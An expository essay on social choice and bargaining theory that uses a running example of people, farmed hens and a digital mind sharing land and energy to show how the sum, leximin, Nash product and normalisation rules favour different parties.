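# Fair aggregation and bargaining between very different parties, and whom the rules advantage

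## What does it mean for a rule to be neutral between very different parties?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences or welfare into a single decision. Condorcet and Borda began it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Bargaining theory studies which agreement several parties should reach when any of them can refuse, and its standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash. Both fields took their examples from human life, such as voters and candidates or an employer and a union. Some writers on ethics and artificial intelligence now ask whether the same rules could settle conflicts between parties as different as humans, animals and digital minds (possible beings that run on computer hardware and are conscious or have preferences). A party here is any being or group whose interests or preferences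 a rule might count.

Such rules are attractive because they are impartial. A formula that uses everyone's preferences without regard to whose they are seems to let people avoid ranking a hen against a person. How far it does so depends on the inputs they give it, as a small example shows.

### People, hens and a digital mind

Suppose that people, a flock of farmed hens and one digital mind share a fixed supply of energy and land. The example assumes that the digital mind has welfare and that anyone with spare hardware can copy it. Three plans are available. The barn plan gives people building land and cheap eggs, keeps the hens in crowded barns and leaves the digital mind a modest share of the electricity. The pasture plan gives the hens open ground, and most of the resulting loss falls on people. The server plan gives the digital mind most of the electricity. People then consume less, including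 fewer eggs, so the hens get a little more room. If the parties don't agree on a plan, people keep the land, the hens stay in cages and the digital mind runs on leftover power. For now, each of the three counts as one party.

A preference is a ranking. Here, people put the barn plan first, the pasture plan second and the server plan third. A utility function represents a party's preferences by numbers, including its preferences between gambles, which give meaning to the distances between the numbers. Suppose people would be equally content with the pasture plan for certain or a gamble with a 25% chance of the barn plan and a 75% chance of the server plan. Pasture then lies a quarter of the way up from server to barn. The numbers 9, 6 and 5 express this, since 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6, and so do 400, 100 and 0. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed the assumptions under which such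 a function exists and noted that if *u* is a utility function for a party, so is *au* + *b*, for any positive *a*. Changing *b* moves the zero, and changing *a* changes the size of the unit. None of the party's choices, however many gambles it faces, can show which version is the true one.

So a 4 for the hens and a 4 for the digital mind need not have anything in common. Saying that they do requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one party's gain or level of welfare is greater than another's (the term is used even when the parties are not persons). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates comparisons of level, of unit and of zero. A question of level is whether a hen at pasture is worse off than a person under the server plan. A question of unit is whether her move from barn to pasture is a bigger gain than a person's loss from more expensive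 eggs. A question of zero is whether life in a cage falls below zero, wherever one puts zero. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Arrow thought that interpersonal comparisons had no meaning, and his impossibility theorem shows that no rule using rankings alone can meet a short list of fairness conditions together. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that Amartya Sen showed that this changes once a rule may use some of these comparisons.

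### Three rules and three winners

An aggregation rule turns the preferences or welfare of several parties into one ranking or choice. A bargaining rule picks one of the available agreements, based partly on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. Three formulas recur in both literatures. In these formulas, *uᵢ*(*x*) is party *i*'s utility under option *x*, and *dᵢ* is its utility at the disagreement point.

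- Sum: choose the *x* that maximises *u₁*(*x*) + *u₂*(*x*) + … + *uₙ*(*x*).
- Minimum: choose the *x* that maximises the smallest of *u₁*(*x*), …, *uₙ*(*x*); if options tie, compare the second-smallest, then the third, and so on (this tie-break is called leximin).
- Product: among options that leave no party below its *dᵢ*, choose the *x* that maximises (*u₁*(*x*) − *d₁*) × … × (*uₙ*(*x*) − *dₙ*).

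The sum is the classical utilitarian rule. The minimum is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls applied it to primary goods such as income and liberties rather than welfare. The product is Nash's rule, which he derived for two parties from three conditions: they never settle on an agreement when another would make both better off; removing agreements they would not have chosen does not change their choice; and in a symmetrical situation they gain equally. With three parties, the rule multiplies all three gains.

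The numbers below are invented, and for the moment the reader should take them as lying on a common scale.

| Plan | People | Hens | Digital mind | Sum | Minimum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 5 × 1 × 4 = 20 |
| Pasture | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Server | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 3 | 1 × 2 × 9 = 18 |
| No agreement | 4 | 1 | 1 | | | |

The sum rule selects the server plan, the minimum rule selects the pasture plan, and the product rule selects the barn plan. Each plan is a different party's favourite.

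Multiplying every number in the hens' column by ten represents their preferences equally well. The sums become 34, 50 and 45, and the sum rule switches from server to pasture. The minimum rule switches too. Barn and server now tie with a minimum of 5, ahead of pasture with 4, and leximin breaks the tie for the server plan because its second-smallest number is 10, against 9 for the barn plan. The same change of scale therefore helps the hens under the sum rule and hurts them under the minimum rule. The product rule still picks the barn plan, since all three products grow tenfold. Anyone who wants to use the sum or the minimum has to fix the scales first, for instance by normalisation, which rescales each party's utility function by a fixed recipe.

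Nash's rule avoids that problem but has others. Nash assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled, that each fully knows the other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. Farmed hens meet none of these assumptions. A defender can answer that the rule is meant as an arbitrator's formula for a fair bargain and need not describe a real negotiation. Nash did speak of "fair bargains". On that reading, the assumptions describe an imagined negotiation, and somebody has to decide what the hens would bring to it. In particular, somebody has to fill in the bottom row of the table, from which the formula measures every gain.

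### Neutral in form and neutral in effect

Most discussions of fairness in this field rely on three conditions. The first is anonymity, which *Equitable voting rules* (2018) traces to the mathematician Kenneth May. It requires that swapping the votes of any two voters not affect the outcome. Applied to welfare, it means that if people and hens traded columns in the table, disagreement utilities included, each formula would still choose the same plan. The second, the Pareto condition, requires a rule to rank one option above another whenever every counted party prefers it. The third is neutrality, which in the technical sense concerns the options and not the parties. It requires that if every vote between two options is reversed, the decision reverses too. A rule that keeps the present use of land unless two thirds vote to change it is not neutral in this sense, because it favors the present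 use. That can be reasonable, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

For a choice between two options, May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to added support. With more options these conditions can conflict, as the running case shows. People rank the plans barn, pasture, server; the hens rank them pasture, server, barn; the digital mind ranks them server, barn, pasture. Suppose that an anonymous and neutral rule picks barn from these three ballots. Now rename the plans so that barn becomes pasture, pasture becomes server and server becomes barn. This produces the same three ballots, each now cast by a different party, so anonymity requires the same winner, while neutrality requires the winner to change with the names. The same argument rules out any other pick. *An Axiomatic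 Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) states Hervé Moulin's general result of 1983: a rule that always picks a single winner from rankings can treat all *n* voters alike and all *m* options alike only if *n* shares no common factor with *m*! (1 × 2 × … × *m*). Here *n* is 3 and *m*! is 6, which share the factor 3. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) quotes Moulin's practical advice that if an election needs a definite winner, the tie-break must favour either some voter or some option. In the example, unless the parties accept a lottery, one of them gets a casting vote or one plan becomes the default.

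These conditions do not capture what most people probably mean when they ask whether a rule is neutral between humans and hens. A rule is neutral in form if it never mentions who a party is, which is roughly what anonymity secures. It is neutral in effect if it favours no kind of party. Suppose people, hens and a digital mind vote between the pasture plan and the server plan. With one vote each, people and hens outvote the digital mind, and the pasture plan wins by two to one. But people and hens each stand to lose only 1 if the vote goes against them, while the digital mind stands to lose 6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that when stakes differ, the way to maximise total utility is to weight each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. With those weights, the server plan wins by six to two.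 Both procedures are neutral in form, but they produce opposite results.

Markets and elections differ in a similar way. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats both as ways to aggregate values, and points out that democracies generally give each person one vote, whereas in a market the values of wealthier individuals can count for more. A hen owns nothing, so her welfare affects a market only through what people will pay for it. This happens even if no trading rule mentions hens. Baum adopts a definition of algorithmic bias on which a system is biased when its outputs favour some groups over others "without a justified reason". We can show by arithmetic that the hens come off worse, but deciding whether that is a bias under this definition requires an ethical view about what they are owed.

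### Baum's three decisions

Someone has to choose the inputs to any of these formulas before applying it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these choices into standing, measurement and aggregation. He discusses the proposal to build AI systems that follow society's combined ethical views, so he aggregates views about right and wrong. He adds that a utilitarian who counts welfare directly faces the same questions, such as whether future generations or AIs count.

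A party has standing if it is counted in its own right, and not only because others care about it. Baum considers robots that manage livestock. If they learn their values only from humans, they may continue the abuse of animals in factory farms, or worsen it by replacing farmhands who have some empathy. Robots that also learn from the livestock may treat the animals better, though this might reduce the supply of meat and eggs.

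In the running case, removing the hens' column switches the minimum rule from the pasture plan to the server plan. The Pareto condition also now ranks barn above pasture, because both remaining parties, people and the digital mind, prefer it. Removing the digital mind instead switches the sum rule from server to barn and the product rule from barn to pasture. Under the product rule, people therefore lose their favourite plan when a rival is excluded, so a party can do worse with fewer competitors.

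Measurement means finding out what each counted party values, which is difficult even with humans. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which discount rates ranged from −6% a year to infinity, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in method. Someone who calls herself an environmentalist may also drive fast, so a system that observes her behaviour will learn something different from one that gives her a questionnaire. Cows and frogs cannot answer questionnaires. Researchers can watch them or scan their brains, but must then guess what the results mean. For beings that nobody can measure directly, Baum sees perhaps no alternative to a proxy, a human who tries to state what the absent party would want. An AI's values might be easier to measure than a human's, since its source code may be open to inspection.

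Aggregation involves choosing both a formula and the units it applies to. Baum's example is the United States Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population, so residents of small states get more representation per person. Treating a whole flock of hens as one party, as the table above does, is the same kind of choice.

Baum argues that these decisions can't all be left to the procedure or to a sufficiently capable AI, because even when a process considers questions about its own membership and methods, how it does so depends on how somebody first set it up. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In the 2024 paper, he says it is circular to derive the three decisions from society's aggregate values, because there are no aggregate values until somebody has made the decisions. He calls this difficulty the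 "democratic imposition problem", a term he takes from Prasad.

This argument looks decisive against the hope that a procedure can relieve its designers of ethical choices. It does not prove that the first choice fixes everything afterwards, since in the suffrage example an all-male electorate did eventually enlarge itself. But women could argue, march and embarrass the men who held the vote, and hens can do none of these things, so the starting membership matters most for the parties least able to contest it. Baum himself allows that social choice may reduce how far designers impose their own views.

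### Advantage without a neutral baseline

People, hens and the digital mind differ in at least five ways that affect how a rule treats them. First, they differ in efficiency, meaning how much welfare each draws from a unit of energy or land. Second, they differ in their power to walk away, since people can live tolerably without an agreement but a caged hen cannot leave. Third, they differ in number, which for the digital mind depends on how often someone copies it. Fourth, some parties are easier to understand than others, and an error in measuring a party's preferences can harm it as much as an unfavourable formula. Fifth, the parties may hold different beliefs, for instance about how much energy the supply will yield in ten years, and may rank the plans differently for that reason alone.

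Asking whom a rule advantages because of such a difference seems to presuppose a neutral result to compare it with, and the table does not contain one. People get 9 under the product, 6 under the minimum and 5 under the sum, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think any of these is what they would get if nobody were favoured. A more modest approach is to compare rules with each other. A rule advantages a party, relative to another defensible rule, if the party does better under the first. "Defensible" is loose, but a defensible rule should at least satisfy anonymity and the Pareto condition among the parties it counts, and somebody should have a serious argument for it.

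One merit of this definition is that it needs no interpersonal comparison of its own. People do better under the product than under the sum because they prefer the barn plan to the server plan, and that preference holds on any scale for their utilities. Which plan the sum picks does depend on the scales, so the comparison has to state them. The drawback is that every verdict is relative to the rules being compared. A utilitarian will reject that relativity, since she treats the sum as the baseline and thinks that under the product the digital mind gets less than it is due. An advantage is also not the same as an injustice. Defenders of the minimum rule, for example, support it because it favours whoever is worst off.

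A single table also proves little about which kinds of party a rule advantages, because changing a few numbers would make a different rule choose the barn plan. To show that a rule advantages the numerous, or the efficient, one has to vary that one difference, hold the rest of the case fixed, and see whether the party does better or worse.

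## Which fairness conditions cannot all be met at once?

Parties with conflicting rankings can vote on the plans two at a time, but the results can form a cycle, as Condorcet described in 1785. In the running case, people and the digital mind prefer barn to pasture, people and the hens prefer pasture to server, and the hens and the digital mind prefer server to barn. Each plan loses one vote by two to one, so whichever plan the parties adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

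Arrow proved that this problem with majority voting is a special case of a more general one that affects every rule based on rankings.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow considered rules that take one ranking from each party and produce a single ranking for the group. He asked for five things:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the group ranking covers every pair of options and contains no circles.
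- Weak Pareto: this is the Pareto condition again, so a strict preference shared by every party prevails.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each party ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single party gets its strict preferences adopted on every pair of options, whatever the others want.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering. Non-dictatorship is much weaker than anonymity, since it would allow one person to prevail on every pair of plans but one. So the theorem does not depend on requiring strict equality between the parties.

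The running case contains most of the proof for three parties. On each pair of plans, two parties disagree with the third. If the group ranking matched the majority on all three pairs, it would be circular, so on at least one pair it must match the third party's preference or be a tie. Suppose that pair is the barn and the server, where only people prefer the barn. By independence, the group must then rank the barn at least as high as the server whenever people prefer the barn and the other two parties prefer the server, whatever anyone thinks of the pasture.

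In a second set of ballots, people rank barn first, server second and pasture third. The hens and the digital mind both put server first and may rank barn and pasture in either order. The parties divide over barn and server as before, so barn still ranks at least as high as server. All three prefer server to pasture, so weak Pareto puts server above pasture, and ordering then puts barn above pasture. By independence, the ranking of barn and pasture can depend only on how the parties rank those two, and the hens and the digital mind could rank them either way. So whenever people prefer barn to pasture, the rule ranks barn higher, even if both other parties disagree. Repeating the step with other pairs gives people the same power over every pair, which makes them the dictator. If the rule had favored the hens or the digital mind at the start, that party would have become the dictator instead.

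### Giving up one of the conditions

Universal domain is the easiest condition to question, because real preferences may be less varied than the theorem allows. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles when the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each party likes an option less the further it lies from that party's favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments consistent with the idea that group discussion moves people's rankings towards this pattern, but hens cannot take part in such a discussion. The three plans also cannot be arranged along such a line, because the middle option would have to be no party's last choice, and each plan is some party's last choice.

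Relaxing the ordering condition does not help the hens either. One rule that relaxes it treats two plans as tied unless every party agrees on which is better. In the running case all three plans then tie, and if a tie leaves the land as it is, the hens stay in cages. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that even if the group's ties may be inconsistent with each other, the remaining conditions give each member of some set of parties a veto.

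Most practical voting methods give up independence. Under the Borda count, a plan earns one point from each party for every plan that the party ranks below it. Barn, pasture and server tie with 3 points each. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of the pasture plan, which every party ranks directly below the original, pasture wins with 6 points, while barn gets 5, server 4 and the copy 3. Adding a similar copy of the server plan instead makes server win with 6. Whoever draws up the list can therefore choose the winner by adding a copy that nobody wants, which puts the hens at a disadvantage because they do not draw up lists.

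Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, every rule that always picks one winner from rankings sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one voter always decides the outcome. This favors any party able to work out which false ballot would help it.

In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), d'Aspremont and Gevers object to the Borda count on different grounds. Suppose three selfish people divide a cake, and in every available division the first gets less than a third while the other two share the rest equally. Between any two of these divisions, the Borda count and majority voting both favor the one that gives the first person less. Neither rule can account for the first person's poverty, because a ranking contains no information about how well off anyone is.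 d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that the Borda count may be a decent way for a group to vote, but reject it as a test of whether an outcome is fair.

### Why better measurement of each party is not enough

In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's framework with utility functions. He proved that Arrow's result still holds when the rule knows how strongly each party prefers one plan to another, as long as it may not compare the parties with each other.

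Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof. Independence restricts the rule to the numbers for two plans at a time. The hens have 2 for barn and 4 for pasture. Because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, 0 and 1 or 0 and 1,000 would represent them equally well. A straight line passes through any two points, so a change of zero and unit can turn one pair of numbers into any other pair in the same order. The size of the gap is therefore meaningless, and the rule can use only rankings. A third plan would give the gap a meaning. For instance, people's utilities put pasture a quarter of the way from server to barn. But under independence, the rule cannot use the numbers for server when it compares barn with pasture.

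Nash's product rule lets each party keep its own scale, but it is not a counterexample to the impossibility result because it violates independence. It measures every gain from the disagreement point, so each comparison of two plans also depends on that third outcome.

Theorists dispute how much this escape achieves. Many social choice theorists now think that Arrow's result leaves a choice between comparing parties and relaxing independence. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that relaxing independence is itself a way of letting comparisons in. The Borda count, for example, treats a step from second to first place as equal for every party, and other rules compare where a plan falls between each party's worst and best options. Some theorists grant this but find it trivial, because even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli's argument is more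 convincing than this objection when the parties are very unlike each other. Giving a hen's second choice the same points as a person's implies a view of how the two compare, even if the rule makes no reference to welfare.

### Which comparison leads to which rule

If a rule may compare the parties' utilities, it can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including a version of independence that lets it use the parties' utility numbers for the two options being compared. If a rule satisfies universal domain and this version of independence, and also treats two plans as equally good whenever every party is equally well off under both, it can use only the utility numbers. Who owns the land, who made a promise and which species a party belongs to are then irrelevant unless they affect someone's welfare. The remaining issue is which facts the numbers express.

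| What the rule may compare | Rule that follows | Conditions in the theorem | Choice in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between parties | Dictatorship | Weak Pareto, continuity | The dictator's favourite |
| Levels of welfare only | Leximin | Anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability | Pasture |
| Levels and units | Sum | Anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability | Server |
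| Position relative to zero, with free units and only positive utilities | Product | Anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity | Barn, if zero is the disagreement point |

Strong Pareto requires a rule to rank one plan above another if some party does better under it and none does worse. Separability means that parties who fare the same under two plans do not affect how the rule ranks those plans. Minimal equity excludes rules that favor the better-off party in every conflict between two parties. Continuity means that a tiny change in welfare never abruptly reverses the ranking.

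The first three rows follow Blackorby and Bossert's survey. It credits the leximin result to a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers, and the result for the sum to Eric Maskin. Both theorems need at least three parties. The sum only needs comparable units, because adding 100 to the hens' utility under every plan raises every total by 100 and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But Maskin's theorem also assumes comparable levels.

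Being able to compare both levels and units does not settle which rule to use. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability then leave two possibilities, leximin and rules that agree with the sum except where sums are equal. Continuity excludes leximin. For example, if one plan gives three parties 2, 9 and 9 and another gives them 2, 3 and 3, leximin ranks the first higher. If the worst-off party in the first plan loses 0.001, leximin ranks the second higher, although the first still has a far higher sum. The choice between the hens' favourite plan and the digital mind's therefore depends on whether continuity is required.

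The last row rests on a theorem by Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. They assume that each party's utility scale has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit. If all utilities are positive, weak Pareto and continuity lead to a weighted product, which raises each party's utility to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Anonymity makes the powers equal. If utilities can also be negative, only dictatorship satisfies weak Pareto and continuity. This matters for the hens, whose lives in a cage or a crowded barn may well be worse than no life at all. The unweighted product fails in such cases. With utilities of −2, −3 and 5 it equals 30, and it increases if the worst-off party becomes even worse off.

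In a general theorem from 1980, Kevin Roberts argued that universal domain, independence, weak Pareto and a continuity condition together ensure that a continuous function of the utilities guides the group ranking. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found that the continuity condition was too weak and repaired the theorem with a stronger one. He notes that the result still does not cover utilities with a fixed zero, freely chosen units and both positive and negative values.

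The product rule works when gains are measured from the disagreement point, because it then considers only plans that leave nobody below that point. But this sets the hens' zero at life in a cage. Measuring from the original table's zero instead gives products of 90 for barn, 96 for pasture and 150 for server, so server, the digital mind's favourite, wins instead of the people's favourite.

### What the comparisons rest on

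Leximin, the sum and the product all satisfy anonymity and the Pareto condition, yet they pick three different plans. Continuity helps separate the sum from leximin, but the other differences in the table come from which comparisons each theorem permits. Someone who believes that we can tell which party is worst off, but not how large anyone's gains are, ends up with the pasture plan, so a belief about measurement favours the hens in this example.

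The theorems do not show how to find the comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a preparatory stage at which an observer picks comparable scales for all parties, and note that other observers need not agree. For humans, Arrow and John Harsanyi offered some support for this step. Arrow discussed "extended sympathy", the judgement that it is better to be me in one situation than you in another. Harsanyi went further and suggested that all humans would share one fundamental preference if we set aside their personal characteristics. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this shared preference a "Holy Grail" and leave readers to decide whether it would bring observers to agree.

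Both arguments rely on what the observer has in common with the party she is judging. A person and a hen share some of this, such as a body that can be injured. A person and a digital mind may share much less, and even if the digital mind talks like a person, its words may not indicate the same states. Blackorby and Bossert allow that a rule could take account of animals' interests, but they restrict their survey to humans. The theorems hold whether the columns of numbers stand for humans or hens, but the assumption that the numbers are comparable is harder to defend when hens are included.

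### Can rough comparisons do the work?

Approximate comparisons of people's well-being can still be useful. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops this idea, which Sen proposed in 1970. Pivato compares a woman who lives in comfort and safety with her family and friends to a man whose family and friends are suffering in a concentration camp. It seems uncontroversial that she is better off, even if nobody could compare two people in similar circumstances.

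Pivato's model ranks combinations of a psychological type and a physical state, but it leaves many pairs of these combinations unranked. The ranking must respect each type's own preferences. Also, for any type in any state, every other type must have at least one possible state that is clearly better and one that is clearly worse. Pivato uses such a partial ranking to construct approximate versions of the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, and he shows that even very weak comparisons can narrow the acceptable options to a fairly small set.

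In the running case, for example, suppose one unit on the hens' scale is worth *k* units on the scale shared by people and the digital mind. The sums are then 14 + 2*k* for the barn plan, 10 + 4*k* for the pasture plan and 15 + 3*k* for the server plan. Server beats barn for every positive *k*, and it beats pasture whenever *k* is below 5. An observer who knows only that *k* is positive can therefore discard the barn plan, and one who is also sure that *k* is below 5 can choose the server plan.

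That calculation took the scale of the digital mind as known. Let *m* be the value of its unit. The sums become 9 + 2*k* + 5*m* for barn, 6 + 4*k* + 4*m* for pasture and 5 + 3*k* + 10*m* for server. If *k* and *m* each lie between one half and 2, either barn or server can win, while pasture can at best tie with server. If both can range from one tenth to 10, any of the three plans can win. So the approach helps as long as the range of doubt is modest, but the range for hens and digital minds may be too wide.

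Pivato's model does not require the parties to consume the same goods, so it can compare a hen on open ground with a person in a flat, but it assumes that all the psychologies are human. One of his arguments for comparability is that people already compare somewhat different minds when they remember earlier selves and choose between possible future ones, but no person remembers having been a hen. The requirement of clear cases may also fail between kinds. If the best life open to a hen contains less welfare than an ordinary human life, she has no state that is clearly better than that life. The same problem arises for people if a digital mind can reach levels of welfare that no human can.

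It also matters why some pairs are unranked. Pivato allows that either a complete ranking exists and we don't know it, or there is no fact about which of the two parties is better off. Research on hens might fill in some of the missing rankings in the first case, but it could not in the second.

### Can resources replace welfare?

Another reply avoids welfare comparisons. *Fair social orderings* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2007) studies the division of private goods, such as land or electricity, where what one party uses is not available to another. Its rules need only each party's own ranking of bundles of goods. They avoid an impossibility like Arrow's by using the shape of indifference curves, each of which joins all the bundles a party finds equally good. This relaxes independence, because the curve includes bundles outside the options being compared.

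An older rule, egalitarian equivalence, uses such curves to compare the parties' bundles. Suppose there are 10 units of energy and 10 of land. The hens care only about land and the digital mind only about energy. People care about both, and are indifferent between bundles in which energy times land is the same. For each party, the rule finds the fraction of the whole supply that the party would consider exactly as good as its own bundle. If the hens have 6 units of land, the digital mind has 6 units of energy and people have 4 of each, then the hens and the digital mind are at 60% and people are at 40%. The hens are at 60% because they don't value the energy that 60% of the supply would include. The rule raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, which here means putting all three at 50%. The hens then have 5 units of land, the digital mind has 5 units of energy and people have 5 of each.

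This calculation doesn't use anyone's level of happiness, so a digital mind that gets enormous welfare from each unit of energy receives no more than one that gets very little. That may suit people and hens, but a utilitarian will consider it wasteful. The calculation also works even though the hens and the digital mind consume no goods in common, so a difference in what the parties consume does not by itself rule out the approach.

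It depends on which goods the list contains. Much of what matters to a hen, such as freedom from pain, does not come from a common supply that the parties divide. If the hens can use only one unit of land, the rule also counts a flock with one unit as having the entire supply, however badly its keepers treat the hens.

The parties must also accept the whole supply as the standard of comparison. Suppose someone includes only 5 of the 10 units of land in the standard bundle, perhaps because the rest is unfit for building, although all 10 will still be divided. The three fractions are now equal at two thirds. The hens' land falls from 5 units to about 3.3, and the digital mind's energy rises from 5 units to about 6.7. People get about 3.3 units of energy and 6.7 of land, which they like slightly less than 5 of each. The shares change even though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody has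 compared one party's welfare with another's.

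## Who gains from the choice of a common utility scale?

A rule that divides resources by a fixed standard does not account for how much each party gains from its share. Anyone who wants gains to count has to put the parties' utilities on a common scale and then combine them. In 1955 Harsanyi argued for adding them. His argument works on any scale, so it does not determine which one to use, and the methods that economists and philosophers have since proposed for choosing one favour different parties.

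### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities. He assumed that each party's preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, so that the party always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. He assumed the same of the group's preferences. He also assumed a version of the Pareto condition: if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum:

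*W*(*x*) = *w₁u₁*(*x*) + … + *wₙuₙ*(*x*)

In the proof, two lotteries that give every party the same expected utility must be equally good for the group, so the group's utility depends only on the parties' expected utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each party the average of its expected utilities from the two, and it must do the same for the group. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

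A planner who doesn't maximise a weighted sum of utilities can end up choosing a plan that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Suppose plan X gives people 1 and the digital mind 0, plan Y does the reverse, and plan Z gives each of them 0.4. A planner who maximises the expected value of the smallest utility picks Z, because one party gets 0 under X and the other gets 0 under Y. But both parties would rather toss a coin between X and Y, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on how an AI should combine people's preferences, uses this kind of case to argue that people who dislike adding utilities had better get used to it.

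One commenter replied with a case about fairness. One agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, while handing the universe to one would leave the other with nothing. A planner who cares about fairness will strictly prefer the coin toss to either certain outcome. Harsanyi's assumptions forbid that preference, because a coin toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its outcomes. So someone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself has a reason to reject his assumption about the group's preferences.

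*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that the theorem leaves the weights undetermined, so even those who accept it still have to find them. The post's author uses this freedom when a commenter raises the case of a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. He proposes multiplying the being's utility function by a small number. Multiplying a party's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, so choosing a common scale is the same decision as choosing the weights.

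The choice of scale can change which plan wins, as a small example shows. Suppose people and the digital mind must choose among four plans, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. People's utilities for them are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the digital mind's are 0.05, 0, 0 and 1. People are happy with half the plans, while the digital mind strongly wants *d* and slightly likes *a*. With weights *w* for people and *v* for the digital mind, *a* scores *w* + 0.05*v* and *d* scores *v*. Neither *b* nor *c* can beat *a* when both weights are positive. Plan *d* therefore wins if *v*/*w* is above 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and *a* wins if it is below.

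### Two recipes for an equal say

The zero-one rule gives each party's worst option the value 0 and its best option the value 1:

*vᵢ*(*x*) = (*uᵢ*(*x*) − worst*ᵢ*) / (best*ᵢ* − worst*ᵢ*)

Rescaling each party's utilities to run from zero to one and then adding them is known as relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. They mainly dropped the part of Arrow's independence condition that prevents a group ranking from responding to how strongly the parties feel. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding to Harsanyi's assumptions an impartiality condition for cases in which two parties have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. This produces the zero-one scale only if "equal strength" means an equal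 share of the distance between each party's worst and best options, and a critic could dispute that definition when the parties are very different, for example when one is a hen.

The more popular argument for such scales compares them to voting. If each voter has one unit of utility to spread over the options, each has one vote and an "equal" say, as Aziz (2019) puts it in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Normalisation also stops a party from getting its way by multiplying all its reported utilities by a large number.

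The variance rule divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around their average:

*vᵢ*(*x*) = *uᵢ*(*x*) / *σᵢ*

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defend equalising the variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh theories that measure value in different units, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between individuals. They make the idea of an equal say precise in two ways. Equalising the variance can be derived from reasonable conditions under both approaches, whereas equalising the range can be derived under only one. They therefore tentatively conclude that equalising the variance is the best rule of this kind.

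The variance rule corrects for differences in how often parties have a stake in the choice. In the example, people have a stake in four of the six pairwise choices between the plans, those that pit *a* or *b* against *c* or *d*. The digital mind has a strong stake in only the three that involve *d*, and the zero-one rule does not compensate it for being nearly indifferent more often. The variance of a party's utilities is half the average squared difference in utility between two options drawn at random (with the same option allowed twice). Equalising the variance therefore evens out the parties' average stakes, so a party that rarely cares counts for more when it does.

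Utilities in the example already run from 0 to 1, so the zero-one sums are 1.05 for *a* and 1 for *d*, and *a* wins. The standard deviation of utilities is 0.5 for people and about 0.426 for the digital mind. Dividing the utilities by these gives sums of 2.12 for *a* and 2.35 for *d*, so *d* wins.

This advantage can be large. Suppose a party values a share *p* of the options at 1 and the rest at 0. Its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so under the variance rule a move from its worst option to its best counts as 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). That equals 2 when the party likes half the options, 3.3 when it likes one in ten and about 10 when it likes one in a hundred. Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* gives the same result, so a party that dreads one option in a hundred and is content with the rest gains as much as one that likes only one in a hundred. In the running case, this could help the hens if nearly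 every plan on a long list gave them tolerable lives.

It isn't obvious that rarity should count for so much. A digital mind whose only wish is for a particular arrangement of its servers may care about that arrangement no more than people care about where they live. MacAskill and his co-authors can answer that the rule equalises influence across choices and doesn't measure who cares more.

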